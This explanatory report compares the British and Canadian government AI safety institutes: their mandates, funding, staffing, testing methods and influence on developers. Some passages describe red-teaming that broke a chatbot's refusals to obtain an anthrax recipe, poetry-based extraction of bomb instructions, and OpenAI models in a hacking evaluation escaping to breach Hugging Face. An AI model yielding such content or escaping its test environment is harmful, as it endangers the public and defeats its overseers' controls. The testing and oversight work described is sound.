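# Government AI safety institutes in Canada and the United Kingdom: mandates, work with industry and influence on developer practice

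## What a government AI safety institute is and how its influence can be judged

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies the harm they could do, and advises ministers and the companies that build them. Britain opened the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024. The United States, Japan, France, South Korea and Singapore also followed the British model, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies.

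Neither the British nor the Canadian institute can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Both have to persuade developers (companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Canada's Cohere) to allow testing and then to act on the findings. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether developers do act on them, and whether they would have done the same thing anyway.

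### How a model reaches the public

The institutes mostly study frontier models. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines these as general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability, typically large language models and often ones that took a lot of computing power to train. Its examples were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the label shifts to newer models as they appear.

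To train a model, a developer's engineers feed a neural network a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Once the model works, the company's staff test it and use it for ordinary jobs such as programming. Finally, the company releases the model, sometimes with limited access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, while giving the British institute access for testing (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

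Governments see little of how models are trained, although an outsider could in principle examine a model at any of these points. The New York Times reported that the British institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The AI Security Institute itself describes its position with developers more favourably, as "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be true, since a developer can explain its general approach to safety without disclosing its training methods.

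A test timed to precede public release can also come too late to catch harm that starts while a developer is using a model internally. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its own hacking evaluations had reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

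Testing before release, usually called pre-deployment testing, gives an outsider the most leverage because the developer can still change the model before customers depend on it. However, the developer may still be working on the model, so the version tested may differ from the one sold. After release, the testers and everyone else can examine the actual product.

### What testers look for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. For example, the British institute sets models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Ordinary customers might never get that far, because developers run classifiers, separate programs that screen for hacking requests. The institute therefore ran some of its 2026 cyber tests with those classifiers switched off, eWeek reported. The results estimate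 the most a model can do and are only a rough guide to what happens in everyday use.

A safeguard test leaves a model's protections on and measures how hard they are to get past. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot declined, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Security people call this red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

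A safeguard that can eventually be broken may still be worth having, so the effort needed to break it matters as much as whether it breaks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other for some kinds of malicious request.

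A reviewer can assess a company's procedures without examining its model. Suppose a moderator at a chatbot company notices that a customer seems to be planning a violent attack. To find out who decides whether to call the police, on what threshold and how fast, a reviewer would read the written rule, interview the staff and check some past cases. The company could fail this review even if its model did well on every technical test.

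Capability evaluations require access to a version of the model with the filters off, safeguard tests require the version customers will get, and procedural reviews require access to documents and people. A developer can grant one kind of access and refuse the others, so a statement that a government "tested" a model means little unless readers know which version the testers had, for how long, and with what protections running. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute addressed this problem in a July 2026 post on what evaluators should share, asking for clear and consistent reporting.

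### Why an institute is not a regulator

A regulator can give orders and punish those who disobey. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online platform up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The AI Security Institute is part of that department but has no comparable power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. That goodwill failed for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

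The British government has so far left binding rules to existing regulators, each of which deals with AI in its own field. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) defended this as more flexible than "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, thinks this leaves an enforcement gap, and in July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). As of 30 November 2026, the government still relied on voluntary cooperation. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations.

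One reason to build such an institute without giving it powers is that the government needs the knowledge first. A government that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has little use for the authority to stop it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him in 2023 that AI was accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. Without experts of his own, he could only take their word for it. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he told The New York Times. Governments also know things about weapons and hostile hackers that companies do not, and the British institute works with the national security agencies.

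Companies get skilled attackers to test their systems at no charge. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said of developers that "they actually strengthen their system with us". Davies is not a neutral witness, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a flaw does less damage when a friendly tester finds it in private than when a criminal finds it in public. Cooperation also lends credibility to a company's safety claims and gives ministers less reason to legislate. Developers have other dealings with the same governments too. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits.

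None of these motives is binding, and they are likely to be weakest when a finding would delay a valuable launch or embarrass the company, which is when they matter most. The institute also depends on the company for access, so testers who want to be invited back have some reason to be tactful in public.

### Grading the evidence for influence

Figures on activity are easy to find. DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. These numbers are a fair guide to how busy the testers have been. They leave open what developers did next, and for that the evidence comes in four grades, strongest first:

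- An attributed change: the developer itself says that it altered a model, a safeguard or a release because of an institute's finding. The likeliest place to look is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.
- A claimed change: only the institute or a minister says that the developer acted.
- A later change: the developer did something relevant after the institute's work, but nobody involved has publicly connected the two.
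- No public information.

A good example of a claimed change is the written answer that Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT, gave to Parliament in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan said the institute had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. He did not identify any model, flaw or repair, so outsiders cannot check the statement. It may well be true. Davies told The New York Times much the same thing, but Davies and Narayan both speak for the British government, so their agreement does not raise the claim to the top grade.

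Taken alone, the 40-fold gap between two models in the effort needed to break their safeguards shows at most that safeguards later changed, without showing why. If the newer safeguards were the stronger ones, they improved while the institute was attacking safeguards. The institute may have caused the improvement, but the gap is equally consistent with developers strengthening safeguards because of their own research, or because criminals and journalists kept getting past them.

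Changes that a developer attributes to an institute also deserve some suspicion, because the developer benefits from looking responsive and chooses which fixes to publicise. They still rank as the strongest evidence of influence, because only the developer knows why it made the change, and the institute or a former employee could contradict a specific public statement.

Even when a change is truthfully attributed to an institute, the developer might have made it anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their own safety teams. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers also seek access to models, and academics in Italy recently used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of one. Suppose an institute reports ten flaws before a launch and the developer fixes all ten. If the company's own testers would have caught seven of them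 a week later, the institute's contribution was catching the other three, plus a week's head start on the seven. Nobody can know how many the testers would have caught, because the launch can't be rerun without the institute.

The case for influence is stronger if the company's own team had already searched for the flaw and missed it, or if finding it took knowledge that only a government has. A major response, such as postponing a launch, is better evidence than a small patch the developer might have made in any routine update. Test findings can also understate an institute's influence. A developer that expects a tough examination may fix problems before the testers arrive, so the testers find little and get no credit for the fixes.

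Confidentiality makes the institute's influence harder to judge. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that produced the anthrax recipe, because anyone could use a published attack until the developer blocked it. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models confidential. The public record therefore consists largely of what the institute and the developer are both willing to publish.

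An institute with no public record of changing developers' practice may have had a great deal of influence or none. The gaps in the record are probably not random. The institute and the developer both look good when they announce that a flaw was found and fixed, but neither gains much from announcing that the developer rejected advice. The published cases therefore probably leave out many individual fixes and also make developers look more compliant than they are.

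### The British and Canadian institutes compared

CAISI is the acronym of both the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, which was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, for example, is about the American body. The OECD's catalogue entry for the Canadian body, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), adds the country's name to distinguish the two.

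The UK's institute is much larger than Canada's. It reports funding of £66 million a year, and the Treasury promised an additional £120 million in October 2026. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Spread evenly, that is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's reported annual funding. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 included a C$50 million pledge to the institute, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the government would expand the institute's ability to conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models".

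| | UK institute | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Budget | £66 million a year; additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | C$50 million over five years at launch; C$50 million pledged in June 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT | No headcount on its website |
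| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement with developers | None mentioned on its website |
| Legal powers over developers | None to compel access or delay a release | None to compel access or delay a release |

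## How Britain set up its institute, 2023 to 2026

The British institute grew out of a programme meant mainly to spread the use of AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure for these models and buy AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also mentioned safety, largely because they thought businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

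Within two months, the taskforce's emphasis shifted to safety. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair and told him to concentrate on safety research before an international summit that Britain would host later that year. AI companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

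The taskforce, which ministers renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, started with very little expertise. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), when Hogarth arrived DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's team had 50 years of combined experience, up from Rajkumar's three, although years of experience don't directly measure whether a government can test a model.

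Hogarth filled some of the gaps with outside partners. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and operate on their own. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on hacking risks. The advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. It also included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so national security officials were involved 17 months before the institute's name included the word "security".

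The taskforce had no special legal status, though Hogarth called it a start-up inside government. DSIT's top civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament for it. Unusually, Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

### The founding mandate

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary at the time (Donelan, 2023). The government published the institute's mandate on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the institute that day and kept its safety research and testing. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that DSIT took back the rest of the taskforce's work, finding new uses for AI in the public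 sector and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. The institute's staff were therefore no longer responsible for promoting AI, but they still worked for the same ministers as the people who were.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as the technology leapt ahead. It also gave it three core functions:

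- "Develop and conduct evaluations on advanced AI systems". The aim was to learn which of a system's abilities matter for safety, how safe and secure the system is, and how it affects society.
- "Drive foundational AI safety research", partly through exploratory projects and partly by bringing outside researchers together.
- "Facilitate information exchange" by setting up voluntary channels between the institute and policymakers, other countries, companies, academics, civil society and the public.

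Ministers argued that the state had to do some of the testing itself. Developers tested their own models without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests related to national security also require very sensitive knowledge. Donelan added that such tests could have legal consequences for private bodies that ran them.

According to the same paper, the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Certification would be hard to justify technically, because even if testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, a more skilled attacker might succeed. The UK government accepted that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities. A certificate would also have shifted some of the blame for a bad release from the company to the state. But under these limits,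 a developer cannot formally fail the institute's tests, so a company that releases a model after a worrying result has broken no rule.

The mandate was also vague about what companies had to do for the institute. Companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, but ministers wrote only that they "will seek" the same for its successor. Ministers were also developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". This was the closest ministers came in the founding paper to asking developers to change anything, and they set no deadline or penalty. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the continuing lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

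### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

At the end of the summit, Sunak announced "a historic agreement" for governments and AI companies to test models together before and after release (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*), though the agreed text committed them to much less.

That text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, the host's record of what a meeting concluded. It listed the European Union and ten countries, including Canada and the United States. It also listed ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration the day before, but Rappler reported that it was absent from the testing session and did not join the agreement.

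The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models for critical national security, safety and societal risks. Developers had a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed within their countries, in line with their own laws. These tests should happen before and after deployment. Governments would plan to share the results with other countries in which the model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately", and to develop shared standards "in due course".

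None of this obliged any particular company to give a particular model to a particular government. The text set no notice period or minimum testing time, and it contained no commitment to fix the problems testers found. The seven technology executives quoted in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* welcomed the institute and looked forward to working with it, but none of them promised in those statements to hand over an unreleased model either.

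The phrase "developed within their countries" also weakened Britain's claim to test models before release. Most of the companies on the list are American, so the phrase, read literally, made the US government mainly responsible for arranging outside tests. Britain's claim to test an OpenAI or Anthropic model before release had to rely on softer wording that preserved each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models deployed in its country. When the White House asked developers in autumn 2026 to withhold new models from the institute, the Bletchley text contained nothing Britain could enforce.

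Still, the statement probably did some good. Ten developers publicly accepted that governments should have a part in testing models before release, which companies had until then handled almost entirely themselves. Fewer might well have signed a stricter text. The institute later tested many unreleased models, which suggests that a loose promise was enough to get started.

### Staff, money and computers

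The institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models expected in 2024, and the main difficulty was hiring people who could write the tests. The taskforce had admitted in its second progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the leading companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field.

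The recruiting seems to have worked anyway. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The AI Security Institute put its technical staff at more than 100 in June 2026, and its homepage still gave that figure in October. The figure excludes staff in policy, operations and strategy, and because it is a minimum, the actual number may have risen between June and October.

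Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government on salaries below those of the private sector. They cite the Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service hiring, as supporting urgent and specialist recruitment. The government also used secondments, in which people join temporarily from another employer. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined the taskforce this way to design tests of how models affect society. The founding paper also raised the possibility of secondments from AI companies. These would bring in current knowledge of how models work, but would also place a developer's employee inside the body that tests developers.

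The permanent staff also raise concerns about conflicts of interest, though milder ones. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, used to run OpenAI's governance team. People with this background know which questions to ask a developer and can tell when an answer is evasive. They may also have friends at the companies they test, or want to work there again. The taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to its appointments, along with the usual civil service rules on jobs taken after leaving government.

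Besides researchers, the AI Security Institute has staff with intelligence backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in June 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the institute says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community and the prime minister's office.

The founding paper promised to keep yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. The institute's website gives its budget as £66 million a year, a figure that predates the Treasury's October 2026 promise of another £120 million. Even without that money, the institute gets about two-thirds of the taskforce's initial £100 million every year.

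The institute also has priority on public supercomputers. At its launch these were the machines of the AI Research Resource, then a £300 million network that was to include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. By June 2026 the institute valued the computing it could draw on, including a planned national "exascale" supercomputing programme, at more than £1.5 billion. It shares these machines with other researchers, so their value is not part of its budget. They are most useful for the institute's own research and for work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A closed model normally runs on computers its developer controls, so testers need the developer's consent to access it, however much public computing they have.

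### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Some accounts give a different date; the OECD, for example, puts the change in January. The February date comes from the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

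Kyle added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how AI could help people commit crimes. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He dropped two subjects from the institute's work, which would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

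"Security" had a different meaning in the new name than in the founding paper. In 2023 ministers had defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Kyle was referring to national security and crime, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud.

Press coverage treated the change as more than a new name. eWeek described a clear shift that put national security above broader social harms, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described it as part of a wider change in government strategy. On the day of the announcement, Kyle also unveiled an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of its models in public services, which probably added to the concerns of anyone already worried that ministers were getting too close to the industry.

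The serious objection concerns bias. A model that treats job applicants or benefit claimants unfairly can harm many people without threatening national security. Ministers had said in 2023 that the institute would examine this sort of harm, and it was the British body with the best chance of seeing a frontier model before release. Kyle (2025) answered the objection in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after Munich, saying that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. Neither, as he described them, involved testing unreleased frontier models, so his answer left open who would check those models for bias.

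Kyle also insisted the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. A rough way to check these claims is to compare the four areas of testing in the 2023 mandate with the research areas on the institute's website in 2026.

| Area of testing, 2023 | Examples given in 2023 | Closest research areas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation, weapons | Cyber misuse |
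| Societal impacts | Manipulation, privacy, bias, discrimination, effects on democracy | Human influence; societal resilience |
| System safety and security | Broken safeguards, poorly protected models | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-replication | Alignment; control; autonomy |

Most of the programme continued. The 2026 list omits biology and chemistry, but the institute offers it only as examples, so the omission doesn't mean that work on them stopped. Kyle had named biological and chemical weapons among the institute's priorities. Research on social effects also continued, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. Bias, discrimination and privacy are missing from the list, and Kyle had said that bias, at least, would be left out.

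There is some evidence that "security" has not pushed out concern about humans losing control of AI. The single area of work that covered this in 2023 corresponds to three in 2026, and Kyle told the committee chair that the government could not ignore the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals using them. However, the lists of areas don't show how many people or how much money each one had, so the balance of the work could have shifted considerably under the same headings.

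In his letter, Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just surprised the world, and Kyle had cited its progress in Munich as proof of how suddenly innovation can come. The institute has since tested DeepSeek's models, though it didn't really need a new power to do so, since open models had been within its scope from the beginning.

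### Who is in charge in late 2026

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and gave its functions to other departments. In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, the government said that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that responsibility would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines Number 10 with core Cabinet Office functions. Neither announcement gave a date for the transfer.

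The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. The new taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services and the economy. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan leads it as AI minister and is the first person in that job to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Its senior official is Ollie Ilott, who ran the 2023 taskforce under Hogarth (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

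In practice, ministerial responsibility seems to have moved. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's senior appointment in September and, with the new business and science department, published Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026). The letter's page on the institute's website still placed the institute within DSIT, most likely because the footer was out of date.

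Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over the reorganisation. Being closer to the prime minister could help the institute, because a call from Number 10 is about the strongest pressure it can bring on a reluctant developer. But the minister who answers for the institute also leads the drive to get AI adopted, and may not welcome a finding that a popular model is dangerous. That tension existed inside DSIT as well, but promoting AI is now the job of a cabinet minister.

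The institute's leadership also changed in the same months. In June, Beaumont was still interim director and Hogarth chair. By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Leung had held two full-time jobs at once, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course", but did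 not say who would take over as chief technology officer.

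## How Canada set up its institute, 2024 to 2026

Canada's institute, like Britain's, has its origins in the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, told a reporter there that he was interested in setting up an institute (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The April 2024 budget included C$50 million for it. Champagne launched it in Montreal on 12 November 2024, a year after the British one opened.

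The institute's funding, planned to last five years, was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI. Like the British ministers who funded the 2023 taskforce, Champagne argued that trust would encourage adoption, which he expected to raise productivity.

On launch day, a senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks the institute would test for and whether it would try to assess models before release. Britain had settled both points, at least in outline, in its institute's founding paper. The Canadian government had presented its institute as part of a wider plan that included an AI bill, but the bill lapsed two months after the launch, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

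### How the institute divides its work

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its goal as advancing "the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. The risks it names are synthetic content, such as fake audio or video that criminals use for impersonation and fraud, and AI systems that are dangerous or hard for people to oversee. The institute also promises guidance for developers, users and the public.

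Canada's mandate is mostly about research, which may include testing, whereas the British founding paper put testing first and research second. Evan Solomon, the AI minister since 2025, kept to Canada's emphasis on research in his opening remarks to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in February 2026. He said the institute brought together leading researchers from inside and outside government. He did not mention testing companies' models (*Evidence*, 2026).

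Three organisations share the institute's work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada houses the institute, and a dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries. The department passes most of the research to the other two organisations.

The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. At the launch, the Government of Canada gave cybersecurity and joint work with other countries' institutes as examples. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 of these projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament. Their subjects included deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new tests for AI models. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, two researchers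 at a Canadian think tank, expected some of this work to be classified (*Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, 2024), so the public may not know about every project.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran Canada's national AI strategy, received C$27 million for its part in the institute, which is to fund scientists outside government. Some of the money pays for research projects, and some helps the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton) hire staff scientists who work on safety.

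A research council guides CIFAR's programme. It includes members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three national institutes, plus three seats for members at large (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR planned to take its first priorities from an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder. Bengio also chairs the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which has helped set the institute's research priorities since February 2025 (Government of Canada, *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*).

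The organisations that help choose the research topics therefore also employ many of the people who could win the grants. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and few people know the subject better than Bengio. But a council made up largely of research institutions is unlikely to push for the money to fund a testing team inside government instead.

CIFAR's C$27 million appears to have come out of the original C$50 million. If so, more than half of the institute's first budget went to research outside government, leaving C$23 million over five years, an average of C$4.6 million a year, for the department's office, the National Research Council's projects and everything else.

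If a developer offered a government two weeks of access to an unreleased model, the British institute could assign its own employees, who already have tests prepared and can work under whatever confidentiality terms the developer requires. A Canadian professor with a CIFAR grant, by contrast, has usually chosen a research question months earlier, has students to supervise, and needs to publish the results. National Research Council staff might be better placed to accept because they work for the government, but the Canadian institute doesn't publish how many of them work on AI safety.

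### What the first grants paid for

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten received Catalyst Grants, announced in June, which fund research that may well fail but would be valuable if it worked. The other two, called Solution Networks, began in November and bring researchers together for longer.

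The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that one part of the programme, apparently the Solution Networks, offered up to C$700,000 per project over two or three years. If both networks got the maximum, the ten Catalyst projects received an average of C$100,000 each, which might employ one or two junior researchers for a year.

In its first year, CIFAR awarded less than a tenth of its C$27 million as project grants. Grant programmes usually start slowly because proposals take time to write and review, and CIFAR also had to pay staff scientists. In February 2026 it announced a further C$1 million for a global AI safety initiative, and in March more than C$1 million for research on AI safety problems that are partly social and partly technical.

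One Solution Network studies fake evidence in the justice system. Someone involved in a court case can now use AI to fake a convincing recording of a conversation, and if the judge believes it, the wrong side may win. Genuine recordings can also become less useful as evidence, because the person recorded can plausibly claim that an AI made them. A solution would benefit courts first, though developers might need to help if it depended on marking AI-generated audio when a model produces it.

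The second network studies dialect bias, where a model works less well for some people because of their dialect. For example, a chatbot trained mostly on standard French might misunderstand a question written in a regional dialect, or a hiring tool might give a lower score to an applicant who writes in one. The researchers want to help build safer and fairer models for linguistic minorities. The British institute no longer focuses on bias, so the Canadian programme is broader in this respect.

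Some of the other work deals more directly with the products developers sell. Mila's AI Safety Studio studies the risks of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and designs safeguards for vulnerable users. The Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. A project called CIPHER is building a human-supervised AI system to help civil society groups detect and counter coordinated disinformation.

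Research of this kind doesn't always need a developer's permission. Anyone can open an account with a companion chatbot, pretend to be a lonely teenager, record the replies and publish the results. Publishing results the company dislikes is harder for testers who depend on it for early access. However, the product is already in use by the time researchers can test it this way. Davidson's account of the first year mentions no developer that changed a model because of the 12 projects, most of which were less than a year old at the time.

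### Joint tests with other countries

The Canadian institute did most of its publicly described testing with other governments. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Canada and other members published joint results from testing models, along with an inventory of tools for assessing risk.

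A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan a series of steps and use tools to carry them out. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work and Canada took part, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore and Britain also led tests of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. These tests are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in a language that its developer checked less carefully.

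The stated aim of the agent exercise was to find better, shared ways of testing. This is worthwhile because if two governments test the same agent and get different results, a developer can reasonably ask which to believe. But an exercise designed to improve tests puts little pressure on a developer to fix a particular model, especially if customers already use it.

### The expansion of June 2026

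Mark Carney's government launched a new national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reports that it contains C$2.3 billion in spending, including C$50 million for the institute. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says this money is to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct the "transparent evaluations" that the prime minister also promised.

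The last of these is the closest ministers have come to giving the institute a British-style testing role. They didn't say which models it would evaluate, how often it would publish, or whether it would test anything before release. "Transparent" presumably means that the public will see the results. A developer may be less willing to give early access to an unfinished model if it expects the government to publish the model's flaws.

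The C$50 million that the strategy promised the institute is probably new money, not a second announcement of the C$50 million it started with in 2024. The government called the 2024 sum an "initial budget", and Mark Schaan, a senior official in the innovation department, still called it an "initial investment" less than four months before the strategy came out, as recorded in the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). The strategy's wording also suggests new money. Ministers wrote that Canada "will invest" the C$50 million to "expand" the institute, whereas they made clear that the C$50 million for upgrading the national job bank came from the 2025 budget.

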